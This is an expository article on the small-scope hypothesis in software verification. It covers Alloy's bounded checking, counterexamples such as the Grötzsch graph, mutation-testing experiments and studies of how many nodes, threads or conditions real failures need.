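# The small-scope hypothesis: checking all small cases, in software and in neural networks

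## Checking every case up to a bound, and the small-scope hypothesis

The small-scope hypothesis is a claim from software engineering that most faults in a design or program appear in some small case, so checking every case up to a modest size will find most of them. The idea dates from the 1990s, when Daniel Jackson and Craig Damon built a checking tool called Nitpick at Carnegie Mellon University. Jackson's later tool, Alloy, made it more widely known. Nobody has proved the hypothesis in this general form, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since it is a generalisation about the mistakes people happen to make. But without it, we could conclude nothing about larger cases from finding no fault up to size five.

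Developers need something like the small-scope hypothesis because tests cover so little. A test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. Developers usually want to establish a property, which is a statement meant to hold for every input or every run. For example, "sorting a list never loses an entry" covers lists of every length, while a test on the list 3, 1, 2 covers only that list. A single counterexample, meaning an input or run on which the property fails, refutes the property, but no number of passed tests establishes it.

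A proof would establish that the property holds in every case. But using a theorem prover, a tool that helps a user construct a mathematical proof, often takes orders of magnitude more effort than writing the design did, according to Jackson (2019), in *Alloy*. Theorem provers also give little help when the property is false, which is the usual case in design work, because a failed proof attempt does not produce a counterexample. Model checkers, which explore the possible states of a system automatically, do produce counterexamples. They worked well for hardware but poorly for software whose difficulty lies in trees, tables and networks of objects.

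Bounded exhaustive checking is a partial solution. The user picks a scope, which is a bound on the size of the cases, and the tool checks every case within it. The check is still automatic and still produces a counterexample when a case fails, but it doesn't prove that larger cases are correct.

### How Alloy checks a design

An Alloy user describes a design as sets of objects and relations between them. A relation is a set of pairs, such as each department paired with its manager. The user adds constraints in first-order logic (statements built from "for all" and "there is"), then writes a claim that should follow from them. Jackson's 2019 article uses the example of a mechanism by which web browsers record where each request originated. The claim is that a malicious server can never cause a browser to send a request to a server that enforces the origin rules. A check with at most five objects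 of each type reveals a flaw in a plausible version of the mechanism.

Alloy stops at a bound such as five because no algorithm can decide, for every design in its logic, whether a claim follows from the design. A tool therefore has to limit its expressive power, automation or coverage, and Alloy limits its coverage.

A toy claim is enough to show the steps. Call a relation symmetric if, whenever it links *a* to *b*, it also links *b* to *a*. Call it transitive if links from *a* to *b* and from *b* to *c* imply a link from *a* to *c*, and reflexive if it links everything to itself. The claim is that every symmetric and transitive relation is reflexive. In Alloy it looks like this:

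```
sig Element { rel: set Element }
check {
  (~rel in rel and rel.rel in rel)
    implies (Element <: iden) in rel
} for 2
```

The first line declares a set of elements and a relation on it. `~rel` is the relation with every pair reversed, and `rel.rel` is the result of following the relation twice, so the two conditions in brackets are symmetry and transitivity. The part after `implies` is reflexivity, and `for 2` sets the scope to two elements.

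Alloy negates the claim and turns the result into a problem about true-or-false variables. Two elements have four possible links, so there are four variables: r₁₁, r₁₂, r₂₁ and r₂₂, each true if its link is present. (Because the scope is a maximum, the real translation also has variables for whether each element exists.) Symmetry becomes "r₁₂ is true exactly when r₂₁ is". Transitivity becomes eight implications, including "if r₁₂ and r₂₁ then r₁₁". The negated claim becomes "r₁₁ is false or r₂₂ is false".

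The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to find values that make such a formula true or show that none exist. Alloy passes the formula to an off-the-shelf program called a SAT solver and translates any solution back into objects and links. Here the solver can set all four variables to false, which gives the empty relation. This relation is symmetric and transitive, since neither condition has anything to apply to, but it is not reflexive.

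A solution is always a real counterexample to the claim as written. If the solver proves that there is no solution, then no counterexample exists within the scope, though larger cases could still contain one. A solver that merely fails to find a solution doesn't give this guarantee. The solver behind Nitpick in 1998 used hill-climbing, changing variables step by step towards a solution. Jackson acknowledged in *An Intermediate Design Language and its Analysis* that it could get stuck and miss a counterexample within the scope, though this was very rare in the experiments.

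### Three false claims

The claim that every symmetric and transitive relation is reflexive already fails for a single element that isn't related to anything, including itself. A plausible argument for the claim is that if *a* relates to *b*, then *b* relates to *a* by symmetry, so *a* relates to *a* by transitivity. But this assumes that *a* relates to something. An exhaustive check at any scope of one or more finds this counterexample.

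The next claim is about graphs, which consist of vertices and edges that join pairs of them. Colouring a graph means giving each vertex a colour so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. A triangle, three vertices all joined to one another, needs three colours. One might guess that two colours are enough for every graph without triangles.

Four vertices have six possible edges, each present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 labelled graphs (the vertices have names, and swapping two names can give a different graph). None of them breaks the claim. On five vertices there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled graphs, and twelve break it. All twelve are rings of five vertices that differ only in how the vertices are named. If the colours alternate between red and blue around the ring, the fifth vertex has a red neighbour on one side and a blue one on the other, so neither colour works for it. A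 user who stopped at scope four would have found no counterexample, even though the claim is false.

Suppose the user now weakens the claim to three colours. The claim then holds for every graph of up to ten vertices and fails at eleven, on the Grötzsch graph. This graph starts from the ring of five and adds a twin for each ring vertex, joined to that vertex's two neighbours on the ring. A last vertex is joined to all five twins. The result has twenty edges and no triangle. If three colours were enough, the last vertex would have one of them, say green, and every twin would be red or blue. Each green vertex on the ring could then be given its twin's colour without a clash, because the twin has the same neighbours on the ring. That would colour the ring of five with two colours, which is impossible.

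A solver can search for this graph too, but someone must first list the colourings individually, because the negated claim is that *every* colouring fails and Alloy's first-order logic cannot quantify over colourings. With eleven vertices, that gives 55 variables for the edges, 165 conditions that rule out triangles, and 3¹¹ = 177,147 conditions for the colourings, each requiring some edge to join two vertices of the same colour.

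There are 2⁵⁵ labelled graphs on eleven vertices, about 36 quadrillion. Of these, 3,991,680 are labelled copies of the Grötzsch graph, roughly one in nine billion, so random testing would be very unlikely to find one.

Most of those 36 quadrillion graphs are repeats. The names of the vertices don't affect whether a colouring exists, and there are almost 40 million ways to assign eleven names to eleven vertices. Symmetry breaking adds constraints that steer the solver away from cases that differ only in names. Nitpick had a version of this early on, which *Faster Checking of Software Specifications by Eliminating Isomorphs* (Jackson, Jha and Damon, 1996) describes. Two structures are isomorphic if renaming turns one into the other. The counts of non-isomorphic graphs show the most that symmetry breaking could save here. They come from *Number of simple graphs on n unlabeled nodes*, an entry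 in the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

| Vertices | Labelled graphs | Non-isomorphic graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 11 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 34 |
| 11 | 2⁵⁵ ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1,018,997,864 |
| 12 | 2⁶⁶ ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 165,091,172,592 |
| 16 | 2¹²⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁶ | ≈ 6.4 × 10²² |

At a billion graphs a second, checking all the labelled graphs on eleven vertices would take over a year, while checking only the non-isomorphic ones would take about a second. But at sixteen vertices, even the non-isomorphic graphs would take two million years.

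### Why a larger scope costs so much

The number of cases grows faster for designs than for graphs, because designs usually contain several relations and their links have a direction. With *k* objects, a relation has *k*² possible links and therefore 2 to the power *k*² possible values. A design with *v* such relations has 2 to the power *k*²*v* states, and adding one object multiplies this by 2 to the power (2*k* + 1)*v*. A very small design with five relations has about 10³⁷ states at scope five, and 2⁵⁵ times as many at scope six. Mathematicians who catalogue algebraic structures face the same problem. In *Cube-based Isomorph-free Finite Model Finding*, Chow, Janota and Araújo (2025) give the rapid growth in the number of structures with size as a main reason why listing them all is so hard.

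SAT solvers can check 10³⁷ states without going through them one at a time because a single conflict among a few variables can rule out an enormous block of assignments. Most formulas that arise in practice have enough structure for this to work, but there is no guarantee that the next one will. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), removed a widely held theoretical limit on how fast any algorithm could solve 3-SAT (SAT with three variables to a condition). It doesn't make any actual check faster, because OpenAI's new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

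Scopes therefore stay small. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a thread on Alloy's user forum, a newcomer was surprised to read that three to five objects of each type is normal. The reply confirmed that scopes are usually small and said this is less of a problem than it looks because of the small-scope hypothesis. It added that a trace, the sequence of steps a system takes from its starting state, often needs a higher limit. Alloy 6 allows traces of ten steps by default.

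### The hypothesis and its first evidence

Jackson and Damon (1996), in *Elements of style*, used Nitpick to check the design of a word processor's style mechanism. The tool enumerated all cases within finite bounds and displayed the first one that broke the property being checked. Jackson (1998), in *Boolean Compilation of Relational Specifications*, stated the assumption behind this method, that "most errors can be demonstrated by counterexamples within a small scope", and called it controversial. Jackson also called the hypothesis purely empirical, because the distribution of errors depends on the specifications people write, and no mathematics describes that.

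The evidence at the time came from one group's experience with its own tool. In almost all the designs Jackson had studied, three objects of each type were enough to expose the flaw, and a few needed five or six. Checking more than six had never revealed more flaws. Jackson also cited a well-known check of Futurebus+, a protocol that keeps the memory caches of several processors consistent. That check covered configurations of up to eight processors and three buses, but three processors and two buses were enough to reproduce every flaw it reported.

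This evidence is encouraging but weaker than it looks. A bounded check can only find faults that have a counterexample within the bound, so the fact that all the faults it found were small is partly a result of the bound. Jackson's 2019 article cites many case studies as confirmation, but in these the analysts tried a range of scopes and saw afterwards that a small one would have caught every bug they discovered, which leaves out the bugs they did not discover. The gap between the size at which the last fault appeared and the size at which the search stopped does provide some evidence. For Futurebus+ that gap ran from three processors to eight, though the three-colour claim would have passed at eight as well. Better evidence needs faults that are known independently of the bounded check, so researchers have deliberately seeded programs with faults.

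### An older relative: the regularity hypothesis

Software testing researchers had formulated a similar idea before Nitpick. They worked with algebraic specifications, which define a data type by equations that its operations must satisfy. For a container of numbers, one equation might be that removing a number from an empty container leaves it empty. Each equation yields a test for every choice of values, and there are generally infinitely many tests. In *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, Gaudel and Le Gall (2008) trace this work to groups around Bougé and Bernot. They define the regularity hypothesis as the assumption that if a program passes every test up to a given size, it passes all of them.

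The two hypotheses are closely related, but the regularity hypothesis is an assumption about one particular program. The tester states it explicitly so that everyone can see what must be true for passing the tests to imply correctness. If it holds for that program, a finite set of tests determines whether the program is correct. The small-scope hypothesis is a generalisation over many designs, so it can be true even if the design being checked is an exception.

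Gaudel and Le Gall warn that testers should use the regularity hypothesis with care and often need to look inside the program before choosing the limit. For example, if a programmer stores the container in an array with a hundred slots and forgets to handle overflow, the program works correctly up to a hundred entries and fails on the next. The equations give no indication of the array's size. Gaudel and Le Gall also note that every testing method makes assumptions about the program, stated or not, since an erratic or "diabolic" system could pass any chosen set of tests and fail later.

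### Most faults, most faulty programs, or all faults

People state the small-scope hypothesis as several different claims, which they tend to treat as equivalent, and evidence for one can be useless for another. In a 2019 article, Jackson goes within two sentences from saying that most bugs have small counterexamples to saying that checking the small cases is likely to find *any* bug. Lecturers at the University of Washington hedged the claim to "most, or at least many" problems. The reply on the Alloy forum said that for many models, meaning whole designs, any property that can fail at all can fail in a small scope.

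One version of the hypothesis is about the share of faults that have small counterexamples. Suppose a hundred programs have ten faults each, nine with small counterexamples and one without. Ninety per cent of the faults then have small counterexamples, and a bounded check finds faults in every program. After the developers repair everything the check found, all hundred programs pass it, though each still contains the fault that has no small counterexample.

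The hypothesis can also be true of most faults but false of most faulty programs. Suppose ten sloppy programs contain a hundred faults each, all of which show up at small sizes, and ninety careful ones contain a single fault each that shows up only at large sizes. About 92% of all the faults show up at small sizes, yet a bounded check finds nothing wrong with nine out of ten of the faulty programs.

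To interpret a clean result, a developer needs the version of the hypothesis about programs, and it has to hold for programs in the same state as the one checked. Suppose half of such programs are faulty, and nine in ten of the faulty ones have a counterexample within the scope. A clean check then lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to about 9%. If only half of the faulty ones have such a counterexample, the chance is still 33%. Experiments that seed faults mostly measure the share of faults that small cases expose, rather than the share of faulty programs.

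The hypothesis is false if it means that one scope is always enough to expose every fault, as the colouring example proves. For any number *k*, someone could claim that *k* colours suffice for every graph without triangles. No graph with *k* or fewer vertices can break this claim, because each vertex can have its own colour. But the construction that turned the ring of five into the Grötzsch graph works on any graph and can be repeated, and each round forces one more colour without creating a triangle, so the claim is false for every *k*. For any scope a tool can check, there is therefore a one-line claim that passes the check and is wrong. For some restricted kinds of system, theorems give a size beyond which nothing new can go wrong. Elsewhere, the hypothesis depends on people seldom making mistakes that show up only in large cases, which is plausible but has to be tested against evidence.

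### Neural networks, tokens and transformers

Unlike the designs and programs discussed so far, a neural network follows a rule that nobody wrote down. It is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, often billions, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in units called tokens, each often a word or part of one. Current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes a sequence of tokens using an operation called attention. In attention, the calculation at one position draws on other positions, and training determines how much each of them counts. The obvious scope for such a model is the number of tokens in its input, and here too the number of inputs to check grows quickly with the scope. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens,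 there are 2.5 billion inputs of two tokens and 125 trillion of three.

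## Experiments with deliberately seeded faults in software

Mutation analysis is a way to seed a program with hundreds of known faults. A tool takes a program that works and makes many copies of it, each with one small edit, such as `<` changed to `<=` or one variable swapped for another. Each copy is a mutant. The tool runs the original and the mutants on the same inputs, and a mutant counts as detected if its output ever differs from the original's. (Testers usually say "killed".)

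Some edits don't change what the program does, for instance because nothing uses the result of the edited line. These edits produce equivalent mutants, which no input can detect. No algorithm can identify all of them, so people have to sort through the undetected mutants by hand. This makes a raw detection rate hard to interpret. A rate of 95% might mean that the inputs missed one fault in twenty, or that the undetected 5% were all equivalent mutants.

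### Ten data structures

The main experiment is reported in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003). Marinov, Andoni and colleagues made between 200 and 300 mutants of each of ten Java data structures, then tested every mutant on all valid inputs up to a small size.

Producing those inputs is difficult because most arrangements of objects are invalid. One of the ten structures was a binary search tree, in which each node holds a value and has at most one left child and one right child. Smaller values go to a node's left and larger ones to its right. With up to three nodes and three possible values, there are 1,769,472 ways to fill in the fields, but only 15 distinct valid trees.

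The generator in this experiment, Korat, finds those 15 without trying every candidate. The tester writes an ordinary Java method that returns true for a valid tree. Korat runs the method on a candidate and records which fields the method reads before returning. If the root's left and right links lead to the same node, for example, the method returns false after reading three fields. Changing the other fields could not change that result, so Korat skips all 27,648 candidates that have the same values in those three fields. Like Nitpick, it also skips isomorphic duplicates. Marinov and colleagues proved that this search misses no valid structures except such duplicates.

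At scope three, pairing each of the 15 trees with each of the three values gives 45 inputs for the method that removes a value and another 45 for the method that adds one. The table shows what happened to the search tree's 272 mutants as the scope grew. I converted the published percentages back into numbers of mutants.

| Scope | Inputs for both methods | Statements run | Mutants detected |
|---|---|---|---|
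| 1 | 4 | 38.46% | 71 (26.10%) |
| 2 | 20 | 79.49% | 190 (69.85%) |
| 3 | 90 | 87.18% | 217 (79.77%) |
| 4 | 408 | 97.44% | 252 (92.64%) |
| 5 | 1,880 | 100% | 268 (98.52%) |
| 6 | 8,772 | 100% | 270 (99.26%) |
| 7 | 41,300 | 100% | 270 (99.26%) |

The inputs at scope five have full code coverage, meaning that they run every statement at least once, but they miss two mutants that scope six detects. Scope seven has almost five times as many inputs as scope six but detects no more mutants, because the last two are equivalent to the original program.

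A quarter of the mutants fail on trees with at most one node, and a developer would probably notice such faults almost immediately. For a program that has had some testing, it is more useful to know how many of the faults missed at a smaller scope are detected at a larger one. Of the 55 mutants that survive scope three, scope four detects 35, scope five detects another 16, and scope six detects two more. No input can detect the other two.

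### A mutant that needs six nodes

One of the paper's own examples shows why a fault can stay hidden up to a certain size. To remove a node with two children, the program replaces its value with the largest value to its left. It finds that value by starting at the left child and stepping right:

```
Node temp = left;
while (temp.right.right != null) {
  temp = temp.right;
}
```

The mutant changes the line inside the loop to `temp = left.right`. On the first pass this makes no difference, because `temp` is still equal to `left`. On the second pass the original moves one node further, while the mutant goes back to the node it was already on and loops forever. (The experiment had a time limit to catch this.)

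The smallest tree that makes the loop run a second time has six nodes: the one to remove, its right child, and a chain of four on the left. Marinov and colleagues give the threshold as five, but in the code they published, a five-node tree makes the loop run only once. Coverage first becomes complete at scope five because no smaller tree runs the line inside the loop. The mutant and the original behave identically on trees with fewer than six nodes, so checking all of those trees does not detect the mutant.

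### Results for the other structures

The detection rates for all ten structures were high, but not all of them had levelled off.

| Structure | Mutants | Detected at scope 3 | Detected one scope below the largest | Detected at the largest scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchTree | 272 | 79.77% | 99.26% | 99.26% (scope 7) |
| DisjSet | 243 | 88.47% | 95.06% | 95.06% (scope 5) |
| HeapArray | 274 | 69.70% | 96.35% | 96.71% (scope 7) |
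| BinomialHeap | 292 | 89.72% | 95.89% | 96.91% (scope 7) |
| FibonacciHeap | 297 | 75.08% | 81.48% | 88.88% (scope 5) |
| LinkedList | 244 | 99.59% | 99.59% | 99.59% (scope 7) |
| SortedList | 231 | 90.04% | 97.40% | 97.40% (scope 7) |
| TreeMap | 293 | 61.09% | 89.76% | 89.76% (scope 7) |
| HashSet | 244 | 90.57% | 91.80% | 92.21% (scope 7) |
| AVTree | 205 | 75.12% | 91.21% | 93.65% (scope 5) |

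The share of mutants killed stayed below 90% for two structures, and equivalent mutants seem to be the main reason. Marinov and colleagues had written FibonacciHeap themselves. They inspected a selection of its surviving mutants, and all of those were equivalent. TreeMap comes from Java's standard library, and they didn't know its code well enough to determine whether every surviving mutant was equivalent. The surviving TreeMap mutants also survived testing at scope eight.

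I find this more convincing for TreeMap, whose rate had stopped rising, than for FibonacciHeap. Going from scope four to scope five detected 22 more FibonacciHeap mutants, and scope five already required 941,058 inputs. For HashSet, each step from scope three to scope seven detected one more mutant, which gives no reason to expect that scope eight would detect none. Still, even if every surviving mutant were a real fault, the lowest detection rate would be 88.88%, which is good support for the claim that small cases expose *most* of these faults.

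An alternative to testing all the small inputs is to test a sample of larger ones. For each structure, Marinov and colleagues randomly sampled inputs within the largest scope, taking as many as there were in the complete set one scope below. The complete set detected more mutants than the sample for five structures, the same number for three and fewer for two.

The complete sets did better more often, but never by more than one percentage point. The random samples did better by about two points on AVTree and more than five on FibonacciHeap. So the experiment doesn't show that small inputs are much better at finding faults than slightly larger ones. The random samples also depended on Korat, which generated the valid inputs they were drawn from. Choosing field values at random would almost never produce a valid structure.

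### Logic programs

*On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment on answer-set programs, which are lists of logical rules that describe what counts as a solution. A solver then finds the solutions. For graph colouring, the rules describe a valid colouring, and the input is a graph and a list of colours. The scope here is the number of different constants in the input, so each vertex and each colour adds one.

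One experiment used 20 problems from a solver competition and 20 kinds of edit, such as deleting a rule, dropping a "not" or renaming a variable, to produce up to 300 edited versions, or mutants, of each problem. For each mutant, a solver searched for a valid input within the scope on which the mutant and the original had different solutions. This search could cover sets of inputs too large to list. For the knight's tour problem, scope seven contained more than 10⁴⁴ inputs, and the check took about 15 minutes.

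For graph colouring, the detection rate rose from 22% at scope two to 43% at three and 95% at four. For a problem called Labyrinth, it was 7% at scope seven and 94% at eight, so finding no faults at scope seven would have been almost no evidence of correctness. At the largest scopes in the published tables, the rates for the 20 problems ranged from 67% to 100%.

Oetsch and colleagues concluded that these scopes were enough to detect every non-equivalent mutant. The tables alone don't establish this, because the rate was still rising at the last scope listed for 17 of the 20 problems. It reached 100% for two of the others and levelled off for the third. The conclusion therefore depends on their inspection of the surviving mutants, which for some problems covered only a random sample.

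Their most useful result for a tester may be a way to estimate the required scope in advance. The estimate is the number of constants already in the program plus the largest number of different variables in any one rule. Every program in the experiment needed a larger scope than this, but only by a few constants. The estimate can only be a rule of thumb, because they also proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether passing at a given scope implies correctness.

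Both experiments had a correct version of the program to compare against, which ordinary testers lack. Testers normally have a weaker oracle (a way of deciding whether an output is right). For example, it might check that a list is in order without checking that it still contains the right entries. With practical oracles, small scopes can still find a high proportion of the errors in answer-set programs, but the results vary from one problem to another. A poor oracle also makes the score unreliable, because an input can trigger a fault without anyone noticing.

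### Mistakes by Alloy students

*Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) used real mistakes from a website where students practise translating English requirements into Alloy. For each of 28 requirements, Cunha and Macedo combined the correct answer with the most common wrong ones. Their tool searched for a set of small examples that would tell all the candidates apart.

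With 16 candidates per requirement, raising the scope from three to seven did not reduce the average number of examples a user had to look at, so the paper described a scope of three as close to ideal. This result is not a fault detection rate.

Another part of the experiment is closer to one. The tool produces no examples if any two candidates are indistinguishable within the scope. At scope three, the faster of its two algorithms succeeded for every requirement, even with 27 wrong answers alongside the right one. So each of the 756 wrong answers differed from the correct one in some case with at most three objects of each type. But the selection of wrong answers probably favoured this outcome. Because Alloy's checks are bounded, a student's mistake that appeared only in larger cases would have passed as correct and never entered the data.

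### Do mutants resemble real faults?

The main objection to the mutation experiments is that each mutant contains a single small edit, while real faults can involve a missing case or a misunderstanding of the whole problem. If small edits tend to have small counterexamples, the detection rates overstate how well checking small cases finds real faults.

Bounded exhaustive testing has also found real faults. AVTree comes from a network naming system, and Marinov and colleagues had used exhaustive testing to find and correct bugs in it before making their mutants. *Automatic Testing of Software with Structurally Complex Inputs* (Marinov, 2005) reports that testers in industry used Korat's technique to find faults in production-quality applications. But like the early case studies with Nitpick and Alloy, these reports leave out the faults that the method missed.

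The usual defence of mutants is the coupling effect, which means that tests that detect all the simple faults in a program tend to detect the complex ones too. Earlier studies had found this for complex faults made by combining several mutations, but those results don't show whether it holds for the faults that developers introduce. Just, Jalali and colleagues examined that question in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they took the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed it, and checked whether adding that test detected any new mutants.

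Existing kinds of edit produced suitable mutants for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would need stronger or new kinds of edit, such as swapping two arguments in a method call. The researchers found no suitable kind of edit for the remaining 17%, or 63 faults. Developers had repaired 37 of these by changing or rewriting an algorithm. In a separate comparison of automatically generated test suites, those that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for differences in code coverage.

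A related assumption is the competent programmer hypothesis, that most programmers write correct or nearly correct code. If so, most real faults should be a few small edits away from the correct program. Stein, Herbold and colleagues (2021), in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis*, tested this by searching for chains of mutations that would reintroduce the original faults into repaired programs. Their sample had 397 faults affecting 471 files. Even with an extended set of edits, they could fully recreate the faulty version of only 27 files.

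Most attempts recreated the fault only partly, usually because a standard mutation can delete a method call but can't add a suitable new one. Assuming that the partial chains were about half complete, the researchers estimated that 60% of the faults they could at least partly recreate were within ten edits of the correct code, and 80% within twenty. They took this as support for the hypothesis, but acknowledged that someone who expected a single edit per fault would conclude the opposite.

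The published version of the study, *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (Ahmed, Schwass and colleagues, 2024), covered 835 real faults from 17 projects. It again concluded that the hypothesis seems to be true, but that the standard mutations lack important kinds of edit found in real faults.

These studies answer only part of the objection, because the size of an edit doesn't determine the size of the smallest counterexample. A sorting program built on a completely wrong idea will probably fail on a list of three, while a one-line fault can take a very large input to expose. The edits in the 2003 experiment swapped operators, variables and method calls but never introduced a new number, so they couldn't create a fault like the array that overflows after a hundred entries.

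One of the 63 faults that Just and colleagues could not match with any mutant was repaired by changing one line of a mathematics library. The library tested whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 times 65,536 is too large to store and the stored result is zero, so the test wrongly reports that one of the numbers is zero. If both numbers are smaller than 65,536, the test always gives the right answer.

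## The size and depth of failures in real software

Distributed systems run on hundreds or thousands of machines, and their failures usually come to light on large installations. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined 198 user-reported failures, sampled at random from severe failures that developers had confirmed. The failures came from five distributed systems: the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis, the file system HDFS, and Hadoop MapReduce, which processes large datasets. For each failure, they worked out the minimum number of machines, or nodes, and of input events needed to trigger it. An input event is something a tester could bring about, such as writing a file, disconnecting a node or changing a setting.

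| Smallest number needed | Share of failures, counting nodes | Share of failures, counting events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 23% |
| 2 | 47% | 50% |
| 3 | 14% | 17% |
| More than 3 | 2% | 10% |

Three nodes are enough to reproduce 98% of the failures. One failure needed more than 1,024 nodes, and all the others needed fewer than ten. Large clusters still fail more often because they have more varied workloads and more hardware faults, which give the events that trigger a failure more chances to coincide.

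One of the HDFS failures involves three events. HDFS keeps several copies of each block of data and numbers each version of a block. A user uploads a block while only one storage node is running, so the coordinating node records that version 100 must be copied to another node later. The user then adds data to the block, which makes it version 101, but the record still refers to version 100. When a second storage node starts, the coordinator tells the first to copy version 100 to it. The first node no longer has that version, so it rejects every request. The block never gets its extra copy, and the data is lost if the first node's disk fails.

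Each of those events is routine, and developers test them all heavily. The failures come from how the events combine, and their order mattered in 88% of the failures that needed more than one event. A small counterexample can therefore still be hard to find, because a system with a thousand possible events has a billion ordered sequences of three. The search is easier because none of the failures depended on the particular contents of a user's data, and 74% were certain to occur once the right events happened in the right order.

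Even the worst failures often had simple causes. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal and then mishandled it. A restart of one MapReduce component took down a 4,000-node production cluster because the code for handling the resulting error only logged a message and had a comment reading "TODO".

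### Threads and memory accesses

Many programs run several threads, which are sequences of instructions that execute at the same time and share memory. A concurrency bug is a fault that appears only when the threads' instructions interleave in a particular way. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) studied 105 of these bugs from the database MySQL, the web server Apache, the Mozilla browser suite and the office suite OpenOffice.

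In a typical MySQL bug, one thread checks that a pointer refers to some data and then uses it. If another thread clears the pointer between the check and the use, the server crashes. Two threads and three memory accesses are enough to cause this, however many threads the server is running.

Of the 105 bugs, 101 needed at most two threads. For 92%, a particular order among at most four memory accesses guaranteed the failure. This helps testers because the number of ways to interleave a whole run grows exponentially with the run's length, while the number of groups of four accesses grows only as the fourth power of that length.

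However, the program must first reach the point where the four accesses matter, which can take a very long trace. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that forcing a chosen order also means controlling the input and many other accesses.

More recent evidence from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a similar figure for threads. In *A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel*, Gong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that one or two threads could trigger 98.5% of 200 bugs. But 27.5% of the bugs also needed an interrupt, a signal from a device that makes the processor suspend its current work and run other code. The thread counts exclude that other code. And 45% of the bugs could not occur in the virtual machines of Syzbot, the kernel's main continuous testing service, because they depended on hardware that those machines lack.

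A tester could therefore try every interleaving of two threads in such a virtual machine and still miss almost half of these bugs. Adding threads would not help, because the missed bugs need a device that the virtual machine lacks. The kernel's concurrency bugs went unfixed for 1,258 days on average, compared with 765 days for kernel bugs in general.

### How many conditions a failure needs

For programs with many settings or input fields, a natural measure of a failure's size is how many settings or fields must have particular values for it to occur. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, that number is two. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted the conditions behind 329 error reports from a NASA system for managing scientific data and compared the results with earlier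 studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. Bryce, Lei and colleagues (2010), in *Combinatorial Testing*, give these figures together with those from a later study of network security software. The table shows the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of conditions.

| Software | 1 condition | 2 or fewer | 3 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 6 or fewer |
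|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions. Some of the higher counts for the browser and server may be overestimates, because the bug reports did not always show which conditions were necessary.

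Testers can use this regularity to run far fewer tests. A device with 20 settings of ten values each has 10²⁰ possible configurations. But each test covers one combination of values for every set of four settings, and there are 4,845 such sets, so around 20,000 well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for every four settings. This is a form of bounded exhaustive checking, with the number of interacting settings as the scope. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) warn in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that testing only pairs of settings may miss 10% to 40% of a system's bugs, or more.

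The table gives little evidence that faults remaining after a product's release need rarer combinations of conditions than those developers find earlier. Two conditions were enough to trigger 97% of the faults in medical devices, which had already reached customers, but only 70% to 93% of those in the browser, the server and the NASA system, which were all still in development. The comparison is rough because the medical devices mostly ran much smaller programs.

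Much of this work took place at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now calls the pattern the interaction rule. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST describes tests of every four- to six-way combination as "effectively exhaustive", but acknowledges that they are not guaranteed to find every defect.

The rule also depends on which values the testers try. Most real settings have far more than ten possible values, so testers divide them into groups and assume that the program treats all the values in a group alike. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after a number conversion failed in its software. The failure required only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4, but a tester who took the velocities from Ariane 4 flights would have missed it in every combination. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that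 the method may work less well for software whose failures depend on a sequence of events, as most of the failures in the distributed systems did.

### A race between two workers

In October 2025, a fault involving just two processes caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud computing company. Its database service DynamoDB was unreachable for nearly three hours in the Northern Virginia region, and many services that depended on it failed.

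The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on timing, in the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS entries. DNS translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how it happened. A program called the planner regularly produces plans for directing traffic. Three copies of a second program, the enactor, install the plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before installing a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place.

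On the night of the outage, one enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list of addresses, a faster enactor installed a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow enactor had made its check long before, so it replaced the new plan with its old one. The faster enactor's clean-up then deleted that old plan, which was now active. This removed every address for the service and left the system in a state no enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore it by hand.

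The computer scientist Murat Demirbas reproduced the race in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025). TLA+ is a language for describing a system as a set of possible steps, and its model checker, TLC, explores every state those steps can reach. The model had one planner and two enactors, and the property to check was that no enactor ever deletes the active plan. Once the planner has issued a few plans, eight enactor steps are enough to violate this property.

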